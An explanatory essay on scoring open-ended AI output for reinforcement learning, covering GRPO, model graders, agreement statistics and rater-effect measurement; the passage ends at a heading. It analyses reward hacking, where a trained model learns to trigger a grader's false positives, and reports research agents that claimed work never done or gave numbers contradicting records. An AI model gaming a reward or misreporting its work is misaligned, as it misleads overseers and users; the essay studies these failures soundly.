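# Grading open-ended AI work that has no answer key

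## Open-ended work and the reward signals used to train on it

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. Developers then shape how it uses what it learned, such as whether it reasons before answering or admits doubt. Much of this later stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, another language model or a program.

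A sum in arithmetic is easy to reward correctly because it has a known answer. Open-ended work, such as a letter of advice, an essay, a research plan or a summary of a long report, has no answer key, and no program can tell good work from bad. The reward has to come from a judgment, and training pushes the model towards whatever is judged good, even when the judgment is mistaken.

### How a reward changes a model

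*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a procedure called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which many developers now use. The model in training (the trained model, from here on) writes several answers to the same question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the model that made the method popular, gives the number as 16. A grader scores each answer, and the procedure then works out how far each score lies above or below the average of its group:

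Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, m is the mean reward of the group, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Aᵢ is the answer's advantage. The procedure makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A separate penalty discourages the model from moving too far from a reference version of itself. Earlier methods estimated the baseline with a second model about as large as the first, which became unnecessary once the group average served as the baseline.

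Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If a grader marks all 16 answers two points too low, the advantages don't change, because the mean that is subtracted from each reward also falls by two points. If all 16 answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

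The formula uses only rewards, so an answer that got its 1 by mistake is reinforced as strongly as one that deserved it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts.

### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, then scores new answers in their place during training. This works for any task on which people have preferences, so it is the usual choice where no answer key exists. But *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that reward models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting.

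DeepSeek's developers had a language model compare answers in place of people, ran each comparison four times with the order of the answers shuffled, and kept the preferred and rejected answers at similar lengths. Even so, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that they used the resulting reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage. More steps risked reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

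Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks an answer against a known answer, a test suite or a formal proof system. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, named the method. The model receives a fixed reward if its answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. The Tulu developers applied RLVR to about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can test. They also tried adding a reward model's score to the check, but the check alone worked better.

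Training on checkable tasks can produce large gains. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model, rewarded only for correct answers and correct formatting, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition. Checkers make mistakes (a crude one will reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2"), but they compare answers with ground truth, a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

A model grader is a language model that scores another model's output. Without a rubric, it reads the question and the answer and gives an overall score, for example from 1 to 10. With a rubric, it also gets a written list of criteria, and the reward depends on how well the answer meets them. Gunjal and colleagues used 7 to 20 criteria per question and describe the approach as a middle ground between right-or-wrong checks and coarse preference rankings. A model grader is inexpensive to run and can score any task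 that someone can describe, but its score is still a subjective judgment.

Developers combine these sources of reward. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run that uses exact matching for science problems with a single correct answer, and a model grader for questions about long documents and for web research. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites work in which combining checkable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone. According to the survey, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) alone fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks because no program can verify the result.

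### The gap in late 2026

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between what AI systems achieve on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Part of the evidence is an experiment from summer 2026, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, each given to an AI agent, a model that acts on a computer over many steps. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model usage. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the output as they would a conference submission.

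The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Their two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them and had themselves already answered the questions in their own way. A larger test points in the same direction. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had nine agents write 15 follow-up papers each, on research directions from scientists at US national laboratories, who also supplied the conditions a good paper must meet. None of the 135 papers met all of the conditions.

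Neither study isolates the cause of the gap. Open-ended projects are also long and require decisions that short exercises don't, such as when to abandon an approach. Still, the reward signal is a plausible part of the explanation, because a checker can grade a proof or a program quickly and exactly but can't grade the choice of a hypothesis. A developer who wants to close the gap by training needs a large number of grades for open-ended work.

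Those grades also have to lead to improvements in the work itself. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers read the drafts over dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly added caveats to their findings and continued the same unpromising research. This is an early sign that sound criticism can improve the wording without changing the underlying work, though the agents received it as feedback during a task and not as a training reward.

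### Why some work cannot be checked

A task without an answer key can still be checkable. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) uses programming contests in which nobody knows the best possible solution. A computer can still run each entry, test it against the constraints and compute its score, which is enough to rank the entries. Difficult tasks can be checkable too. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Work is uncheckable for other reasons, four of which come up often.

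An open-ended task may have several equally good answers. Two summaries of the same report can be equally useful but have hardly a sentence in common, so grading by similarity to a reference summary would unfairly penalize one of them. Answers can also succeed in part, and *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) argues that a grader should assess validity, completeness and presentation separately rather than give a single verdict. One way around the problem is to train on something else. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns the open-ended task into a game with a hidden spy. The software assigns the spy's identity and can therefore check it exactly, but this check doesn't measure the quality of the writing.

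An answer may exist but take too long to establish. Someone with enough time could settle whether a paper's experiments support its conclusion, for example. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in-depth grading took experts days, which is why the study covered only two papers. Conference reviewers have a few hours, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, doesn't ask them to verify every line. Training needs far more grades. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 512 answers per step over 10,400 steps, which works out to more than five million graded answers for R1-Zero alone.

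Only an expert can judge some open-ended work. An unfinished follow-up paper in plasma physics may look finished to an outsider, even one with unlimited time to read it. The scientists who proposed the follow-ups in Welleck's benchmark also supplied the conditions, since few other people would know what each paper had to show.

Sometimes the result of a piece of work is known only years later. Kapoor and colleagues mention clinical trials, which are slow because of regulation and safety risks. A model's plan for developing a new drug has to be graded during training, long before clinical trials could show whether the drug works.

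These causes overlap, and most real tasks also have checkable parts. Welleck's benchmark needed scientists to say what a good paper would contain, but it also included an integrity check, which 114 of the 135 papers failed. Most often, the agent had claimed work it never did or given numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. A grader can find faults like these by comparing the paper with the record, without judging whether the research was worth doing.

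### A reader on warfarin asks about ibuprofen

Someone who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, might ask a chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for knee pain. Gomez Lumbreras, Reese and colleagues (2022) staged a very similar conversation between doctors and patients in *Shared Decision-Making for Drug-Drug Interactions*.

Part of a good answer comes from the literature. Ibuprofen, which is sold without a prescription, is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID). Taking an NSAID with warfarin nearly doubles the risk of bleeding in the stomach or gut compared with taking warfarin alone. A recent review, *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants*, cites a Danish study of 51,794 patients on anticoagulants, the class of drugs that includes warfarin. In that study, NSAID use was associated with about 2.2 times the rate of stomach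 or gut bleeding and 2.1 times the rate of bleeding inside the skull. A grader can check an answer against these facts. A simple checker would struggle even with this, because it can search for the word "bleeding" but can't easily tell a warning from a reassurance.

The rest of the answer calls for judgment. How much a doubled risk matters depends on the reader's age, other medicines and any earlier bleed, none of which the question mentions. The AI could ask about these first, or advise against ibuprofen straight away and explain why. It has to weigh the pain against the danger, and decide how much to alarm the reader and how prominently to suggest physical therapy or a call to the doctor. A brief, firm reply and a longer one with questions might be equally good. Waiting to see what happens wouldn't show how good a reply was either, because a reader who takes the ibuprofen and doesn't bleed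 may have been lucky.

An answer could pass every factual test and still help the reader very little. Gomez Lumbreras and colleagues report that doctors often override the standard electronic warnings about drug interactions, and that these warnings don't account for the patient's circumstances and preferences. In their experiment, all 12 doctors could look up the interaction online, and six also had a tool that estimated the individual patient's risk and laid out alternatives. Those six rated their consultations much higher for presenting different options (an average of 5.7 against 1.8), but the two groups' ratings hardly differed on whether doctor and patient reached an agreement. This is slight evidence, because the experiment had so few doctors and they all rated themselves.

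### Random and systematic error

Any grader of the warfarin answers will sometimes be wrong, and the kind of error matters a great deal for training. A random error has nothing to do with what the answer contains. For example, a tired person gives a 6 instead of a 7, or the same model grader gives different marks on two runs. A systematic error depends on some property of the answer, as when a grader favours long replies or a certain phrase. Gupta and Joshi make the same distinction, and add that a trained model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error but not a random one.

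To see why from the advantage formula, suppose the grader adds an undeserved point to one answer in ten at random. These answers have nothing in common, so their effects on training largely cancel over thousands of questions. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

Suppose the grader adds a point whenever an answer ends by telling the reader to consult a doctor. If 4 of 16 otherwise equal answers end that way, their advantage is +1.73 and that of the others is −0.58, the same as if the 4 had been right and the rest wrong. The closing line becomes more common with each round of training. Once all 16 answers include it, the extra point no longer affects their advantages, so the reward gives the model no reason to drop the line. The line may well be good advice for a reader on warfarin, which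 is presumably why the grader came to favour it. The harm comes when an answer that recommends the ibuprofen earns the same point for including it.

A false positive is credit that the work doesn't deserve, and it is exploitable if the trained model can learn to trigger it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate, and that exploitable false positives can make training stall or collapse even when they are rare at the start. A trigger that never appears in the sampled answers does no harm, but if it appears in one answer out of 16 and only that answer earns the point, the answer gets an advantage of 3.87, the largest the formula allows in a group of that size.

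## How far graders agree with one another

Even expert graders give the same piece of open-ended work very different scores. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, asked 53 distinguished readers to grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-grade scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. The researchers didn't tell them what to reward, because they wanted to expose the differences of opinion in ordinary grading.

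No paper received fewer than five different grades, and 94% received seven, eight or all nine possible grades. The median correlation between readers was .31, where 0 means that two readers' grades are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. At .31, one reader's grades account for about a tenth of the variation in another's.

The researchers attributed more than half of the variation in grades to random error or the tastes of individual readers. In the rest they found a core of agreement about general merit, together with five "schools of thought", which they identified by factor analysis, a method for finding readers whose grades tend to rise and fall together. Haswell's (2014) review essay on Diederich's career, *Paul B. Diederich?*, lists the five qualities behind the groups as ideas, mechanics (errors in spelling, grammar and the like), organization, wording, and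 flavor (personal style). A paper with an original argument and poor spelling could get a high grade from one group and a low one from another, even if everyone read it carefully.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of answers to which two graders give the same score. It doesn't correct for chance, so two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree on about 82% of them. Percent agreement also counts a one-point difference the same as an eight-point difference.

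Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each score. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. In each of two example sets of 100 answers, two graders mark every answer pass or fail and disagree on ten. Each grader passes five answers that the other fails, so both pass the same number.

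| | Half the answers pass | 90% of the answers pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass | 45 | 85 |
| Both graders fail | 45 | 5 |
| Graders disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | .80 | .44 |

If the graders never failed the same answer (90 joint passes, no joint fails), kappa would be about −.05, even though they would still agree on 90% of answers. This happens in practice. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their limits, reports a model grader whose kappa with human annotators was .85 on one kind of violation and slightly below zero on two others. Violations were rare, so a few disagreements were enough to lower kappa that far. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which covers human-rights cases, three annotators disagreed in only 11 of 240 cases about whether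 a step of legal reasoning occurred. Their ratings on the five-point quality criteria were within a point of each other about 90% of the time. Yet their chance-corrected agreement on comprehensiveness was only .09, because nearly all the ratings were at the top of the scale.

Both papers treat such low figures largely as a statistical artifact, which seems too generous to the graders. In the example where 90% pass, at least one grader failed 15 answers, but both failed only five of them. Where half pass, at least one grader failed 55 answers, and both failed 45 of them. If a reward is supposed to pick out the occasional bad answer, the lower kappa reflects a real problem. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the corrected figures, so readers can see whether the graders disagree often or only about rare cases.

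For scores on an ordered scale, quadratic weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size:

κ_w = 1 − (mean squared difference observed) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

Quadratic weighted kappa counts a four-point difference sixteen times as much as a one-point difference, so it gives little weight to small, frequent disagreements. Suppose one grader uses the scores 1 to 5 equally often and another always gives one point more. They never agree exactly and their ordinary kappa is negative, but their quadratic weighted kappa is .80 and their correlation is 1. Which figure is right depends on how the scores will be used. The extra point matters a great deal if 4 is the pass mark, but in GRPO the two graders would train the model identically.

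Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders and with missing scores, and it can weight disagreements by size or count them all equally. It is therefore the usual choice for a large pool in which each person grades only some of the work. But it gives one number for the whole pool, so it can't show whether everyone disagrees a little or one person disagrees with everyone else. Like kappa, it drops when nearly all the scores are the same.

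The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works rather than between the graders. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports it for a single reviewer and for the average of several, which is more reliable. The ICC also depends on how much the works vary in quality, so careless graders can get a higher ICC on a mix of excellent and hopeless essays than careful graders get on a set of similar ones. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators gave every item a 5 on one criterion, so the ICC was undefined even though they agreed completely.

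The variety of the sample matters for training too. GRPO compares answers from one model to one question, and these are usually more alike than answers from different models to different questions. A grader that is good at comparing varied answers can still be poor at comparing similar ones. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), trained people rated 60 one-sentence interpretations that five models had written of interview excerpts. A model grader's scores followed the broad differences between the five models but diverged from the human ratings on individual excerpts, especially where the speaker's meaning wasn't literal.

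### Experts and model graders on the same AI output

HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations released by OpenAI in 2025, has the largest body of expert grades. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Each physician read a conversation, a model's response and one of 34 criteria, and decided whether the response met the criterion. Nearly all of the 29,511 cases had two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. Since 77% of the verdicts were favourable, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. A rough calculation from these totals puts the physicians' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, a little below .4.

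*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design for law and finance. Two experts and several model graders marked each criterion as present or absent in responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. The designers had required criteria on which most readers would agree, so some of the agreement came from that requirement. An independent expert endorsed 93.9% of the criteria as things to look for, but experts agreed much less about whether a response contained them.

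*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, asks graders for an overall preference instead. Professionals compared unlabeled pieces of work from their own occupation, such as spreadsheets or legal memos, some made by people and some by models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The researchers counted full agreement when two graders made the same choice, half when only one of them called a tie, and none when they chose opposite sides, and they didn't correct for chance. Their model grader, based on GPT-5, made the same comparisons on the 220 public tasks, except for 12 that it couldn't grade reliably.

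A newer study, *FinResearchBench II* (2026), compared three financial analysts with three frontier models on 4,052 decisions about whether a report met a criterion. The table gives the results of all four studies. Macro F1 scores agreement on "met" and "not met" separately and averages the two scores, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. In the earlier example where 90% of answers pass, macro F1 is .72.

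| Work graded | Source | Statistic | Expert with expert | Model grader with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench: medical conversations | Borgohain and Mariathas | Macro F1 | .57 to .73, depending on theme | .709 (GPT-4.1) |
| PRBench: law and finance | Akyürek and colleagues | Kappa | .589 | .605 (GPT-4.1), .603 (o4-mini), .535 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| PRBench: law and finance | Akyürek and colleagues | Macro F1 | .813 | .802, .801, .765 (same models) |
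| GDPval: professional work | Patwardhan and colleagues | Agreement, half credit for ties | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| Financial research reports | *FinResearchBench II* | Kappa | .622 | .694 |

On narrow yes-or-no criteria, the better model graders match experts about as well as experts match each other, or slightly better. On GDPval's overall preferences, the model grader agrees with experts five percentage points less often than experts agree with each other. Two graders flipping coins would agree about half the time. Above that 50% baseline, the model grader's agreement with experts is roughly a quarter lower than the agreement between experts.

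Other figures from 2026 are similar. *LexRubric* (2026) reports an average kappa of .589 between a model grader and three legal experts on 50 tasks, and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found kappas from .59 to .88 in ten medical studies. Stronger models haven't clearly raised agreement on HealthBench. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models from three companies, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, grade 1,000 of its cases. The models' verdicts matched the physicians' at a macro F1 between .62 and .69, depending on the wording of the rubric. The sample differed from the one used for GPT-4.1, and all five models ran at low reasoning settings, so this isn't evidence of decline. The result fits Borgohain and Mariathas's explanation for GPT-4.1's score, that physicians disagree with one another on more than a fifth of cases, which limits how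 closely any grader can match them.

### Whether matching the experts is enough

Results like PRBench's suggest an argument for replacing expert graders with models. Open-ended work has no ground truth, so expert judgment is the best standard available, and any qualified expert is an acceptable grader. If a model agrees with an expert as well as a second expert does, it can replace the second expert with no loss and at a much lower cost.

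*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turned this reasoning into a statistical test. The test sets aside each human grader in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining graders about as well as that person did. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to data in which different people graded different items. Its procedure draws three human scores for each item, replaces one with the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. It repeats this many times with resampled items, and the model passes if the panels that include the model show at most 10% more disagreement than the all-human panels, allowing for sampling error. Of 201 pairings of a model with a dataset, 35.3% passed with ordinary prompting and 47.3% passed with the best prompt for each pairing. Any claim that a model matches the experts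 therefore needs to be tested on the task at hand.

Comparisons of model-human agreement with human-human agreement should also use the same kind of human score for both. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five model graders with three human raters on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On whether an answer met the constraints of the task, the models' scores correlated .418 with those of an individual rater, against .474 between two raters. The models' correlation rose to .519 against the average of the three raters, which made the models seem to beat the humans. The correlation rose because an average contains less random error than one person's score, so other scores usually correlate better with it.

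In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a model grader correlated .715 with the average of 16 experts, while pairs of experts correlated only .158. A fairer benchmark for the model is how well a single expert would correlate with the average of 16 colleagues, which is about .34 if the experts were equally good. The model's correlation is still higher, but by a smaller margin.

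Even if every comparison were fair, I would still doubt the argument, mainly because an agreement statistic reflects how many errors graders make but not which answers they misjudge. If two doctors grade replies to the reader on warfarin as pass or fail, and each misjudges a random tenth of them, they agree 82% of the time. A model grader that also misjudges a tenth, but always passes bad replies that end by recommending a doctor, agrees with each doctor 82% of the time too, so the statistic doesn't distinguish it from them.

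The model grader and the doctors are no longer interchangeable once the trained model learns to add the closing line. The model grader is then wrong far more than a tenth of the time, while the doctors' error rate stays the same. The agreement measured beforehand applies to replies that the trained model no longer writes.

GDPval shows that agreement can depend on who produced the work. Its grader agreed less with experts on output from capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that models often favour their own responses. They recommend human experts as the main graders. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three frontier models, whose members reached macro F1 scores of .794 to .813 against human graders. These scores are within the range for human experts, but the researchers treat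 the panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth.

Experts sometimes agree so little that matching them is no achievement, as with annotators whose alpha is .09. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where human alpha is at least .2. The argument works best for labelling a fixed set of answers on which experts agree reasonably well and which nobody is optimizing. Choosing a reward, by contrast, requires knowing what the grader gets wrong.

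Agreement among model graders doesn't show that they agree with people. In the study of human-rights cases, the model graders agreed with one another on comprehensiveness more than the human annotators did (an alpha of .41 against .09), but each model correlated only .16 to .33 with the human consensus. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar pattern in judgments of whether an answer's language was acceptable. Two models' scores correlated .356, about the same as two people's (.357), but a model's and a person's correlated only .207.

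To improve a rubric, Han and Kim found the clauses on which five model graders disagreed most and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them. On a set of news summaries, this raised the graders' agreement with one another, measured by alpha, by .069, a clear gain. Their agreement with expert ratings changed by −.007, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Noise and differences in standards

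The cause of disagreement among experts determines whether it is a fault that should be removed. Borgohain and Mariathas use three categories from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021). Level noise comes from a grader being consistently severe or lenient, pattern noise from a grader reacting in their own way to particular cases, and occasion noise from one grader judging the same case differently at different times.

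One analysis of HealthBench verdicts attributes 2.4% of the variance to the physician, 15.8% to the criterion (some are easier to meet than others), and the remaining 81.8% to the individual case. It treats this last part as pattern and occasion noise, but the 81.8% must also include real differences in quality, because the statistical model has no separate term for the response. The rate at which two physicians reach different verdicts implies that disagreement makes up about 60% of the total variance. On either estimate, differences in how strict physicians generally are explain very little of the variance.

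No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate occasion noise from pattern noise. Occasion noise could be substantial. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread biopsies with atypia, a borderline diagnosis, confirmed their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. Much of the disagreement between two such pathologists would not reflect a difference in their standards.

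Graders also disagree when a question lacks information. In HealthBench, physicians labeled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty involved. Graders split on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of those where medicine has no settled answer, and 28.0% of those where the question was ambiguous or left out context. The warfarin question is an example of the last group. One doctor may imagine a healthy fifty-year-old and another a frail patient of eighty, so they grade the same reply differently even though they agree about the medicine. Adding the missing facts might bring their grades closer. But these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better questions would not remove most of it.

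The schools of thought in the 1961 study are harder to dismiss as noise, because random errors don't sort readers into groups. A reader who gives a paper the same low grade a month later, and cites its organization both times, is applying a standard. Consistency doesn't make that standard defensible. A doctor who wrongly believes that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin will also grade consistently. To tell a reasonable difference of emphasis from a shared mistake, someone has to ask the graders for their reasons.

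People disagree about what to do with reasonable differences between graders. Critics of the 1961 study, once including Haswell, thought it oversimplified how people read, and one charged that it "set out to simplify and standardize" the evaluation of writing. Haswell later came to think that this misjudged Diederich, who had developed a scoring scale from the five qualities. On this reading, the scale was meant to give teachers a "common vocabulary" for working out why they disagreed, not to reduce each paper to a single score.

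Averaging is an excellent remedy for random error. If two graders correlate r on average, the reliability of the mean of k graders is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When r is .31, as in 1961, the average grade from five readers has a reliability of .69. With ten readers it rises to .82, and with all 53 to .96, so another 53 readers from the same six fields would rank the papers in almost the same order. But that order would be a compromise between five standards. A brilliant paper full of errors could get the same average as a dull one that everybody thought mediocre, and a panel with more lawyers or fewer scientists might rank them differently.

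In training, averaging can also give a modest majority the same effect as unanimity. Suppose that six out of ten doctors score a brief, firm reply to the warfarin question 8 and a longer one with questions 4, while the other four do the opposite. The brief reply averages 6.4 and the longer one 5.6. If half the answers in a group are of each kind, GRPO gives the brief ones an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1. Unanimous doctors would produce the same advantages, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Over many questions, this pushes the model to give up a style that 40% of the doctors consider better.

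Averaging graders' scores doesn't remove errors that all the graders share. Mukherjee and colleagues found that adding more model graders brought the average closer to the models' common view but no closer to the human view. Omar and colleagues suggest running their replacement test separately within each group of people, since a model can pass on the whole pool while disagreeing with a minority.

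## Separating the quality of the work from the habits of the grader

A low score can come from weak work or from a strict grader, and the score alone doesn't show which. Researchers in educational measurement have studied this problem in human graders for about a century. They have several graders score the same work, then use the pattern of scores to estimate the quality of the work and each grader's habits.

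### Reliability as a share of the variation

Classical test theory, the oldest of these methods, treats a score X as the sum of two parts:

X = T + E

T is the true score, meaning the average that the work would get from an unlimited number of similar graders. E is the error in this particular score. If the errors have nothing to do with the true scores, the two variances add up to the variance of the scores, and reliability is the share that comes from T:

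reliability = σ²(T) / (σ²(T) + σ²(E))

Two graders of the same work share T but not E, so the correlation between their scores equals the reliability of a single grader. The correlation of .31 among the 1961 readers therefore means that about 31% of the variation in a typical reader's grades came from differences between papers that other readers saw too. (The earlier figure of a tenth is .31 squared, and it is lower because both readers' grades contain error.)

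Averaging the scores of k graders leaves T as it was and divides the variance of E by k, provided that the errors are independent. If a single grader's scores have a variance of 1, the true part is r and the error is 1 − r. The reliability of the average is then

R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which also produced the earlier figures for panels of five, ten and 53 readers. Solving it for k gives the number of graders that a chosen reliability requires:

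k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

With r at .31, a reliability of .80 takes 8.9 readers, so nine in practice. A reliability of .90 takes about 20.

High reliability doesn't make the true score, T, correct. If every reader overvalues long papers, a new reader will overvalue them too, and the undeserved credit counts as part of T.

Reliability, like the intraclass correlation, depends on how varied the works are. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers, each against ten yes-or-no criteria. Zhu had built the answers from known parts, so the correct verdicts were certain. The grader got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. A common reliability coefficient, which measures how consistently the ten criteria rank the answers, was .522 for the grader's verdicts and .523 for the correct ones. In simulations with the same error rate,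 the coefficient ranged from .01 to .68 depending on how much the answers differed.

Comparing the grader's verdicts with the correct ones showed that it gave credit for 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked and denied credit for only 0.1% of those it contained. Nearly all its errors were false positives, which the reliability coefficient did not reveal.

### Works, graders, tasks and occasions

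Classical test theory puts every kind of error into the single term E. Generalizability theory splits E by source, so that an examiner can work out whether to pay for more graders or more tasks. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, explains it with an invented writing test in which everyone writes on the same prompts and every rater scores every essay. The variance of a single score then has seven parts:

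| Source | Meaning | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Some people write better than others | .25 |
| Prompt | Some prompts are harder | .06 |
| Rater | Some raters are stricter | .02 |
| Writer and prompt | A writer does better on some prompts than on others | .15 |
| Writer and rater | A rater favours some writers | .04 |
| Prompt and rater | A rater is stricter on some prompts | .00 |
| Remainder | Everything else | .12 |

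To predict the effect of a larger test, the examiner divides each part that involves prompts by the number of prompts, and each part that involves raters by the number of raters. For ranking writers, the error is the sum of the parts that affect writers differently. With three prompts and two raters, this error is .15/3 + .04/2 + .12/6 = .09, and the reliability is .25/(.25 + .09), or .74.

The same arithmetic shows how to divide a fixed amount of grading between raters and essays. Four raters scoring one essay per writer give a reliability of .57, while one rater scoring four essays per writer gives .70. With a single essay, even unlimited raters couldn't raise the reliability above .63, because one essay doesn't show how the writer does on other prompts.

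If the score has to reach a fixed mark, the difficulty of the prompts and the strictness of the raters also count as error. In Brennan's example with three prompts and two raters, this raises the error from .09 to .12 and lowers the reliability from .74 to .68.

The occasion can also be a source of error. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) describes a design in which people perform the same tasks on two occasions before different observers. For a model grader, a new occasion is another run on the same answer.

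A developer measuring how well a model gives medical advice can average over many questions as well as many graders. But a reward applies to one answer to one question, so the developer can make it more reliable only by adding graders or runs, not more questions.

### Estimating each grader's strictness

Myford and Wolfe's *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) covers five habits of graders. The first is a steady tendency to score low (severity) or high (leniency). Central tendency is a reluctance to use the ends of the scale. Halo occurs when a general impression affects scores for separate qualities, for example when a reader who likes an essay's argument also marks its spelling generously. The other two are randomness and differential severity, which is strictness towards some kinds of work but not others.

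Many-facet Rasch measurement estimates severity together with the quality of the work. Leaving aside some of the indexing in Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, its equation is

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = B − D − C − Fₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a grader gives score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of score k − 1. B is the quality of the work, D is the difficulty of the criterion, C is the severity of the grader, and Fₖ is the threshold for score k, or how hard it is to get k rather than k − 1. If the right-hand side equals 0.5, the odds of k over k − 1 are 1.65 to 1, a probability of 62%. Between the same two scores, a grader one unit more severe gives the same work the higher one only 38% of the time.

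This method works even if each grader sees only part of the work, as long as shared pieces link the graders. Without those links, a grader's low average could come from strict grading or from weak work. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a chapter by Thomas Eckes, uses 307 essays from a test of German as a foreign language. Two trained graders scored each essay, and one further grader rescored two essays from each colleague's pile to complete the links.

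One pair of these raters gave the same level to only 5 of 21 essays, although their scores correlated .66. In the other 16, the same rater always gave the higher level. This indicates that one rater was more severe than the other. Training had not removed that difference, but an examiner can estimate and remove it.

Correcting for severity doesn't remove other differences between graders. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the Rasch equation to scores of 1,600 news summaries, once for 17 small open models and once for eight people. They then measured how far the actual scores were from the equation's predictions. Between the larger models and the human experts, the estimates of quality correlated at .69, but the sizes of these gaps correlated at only .09. The models' scores were especially erratic on whether a summary was consistent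 with its source, and the people's on whether it was coherent. A developer who corrects for severity would still need human checks on cases that are easy for people but hard for the models.

### Twelve model graders and 2,377 essays

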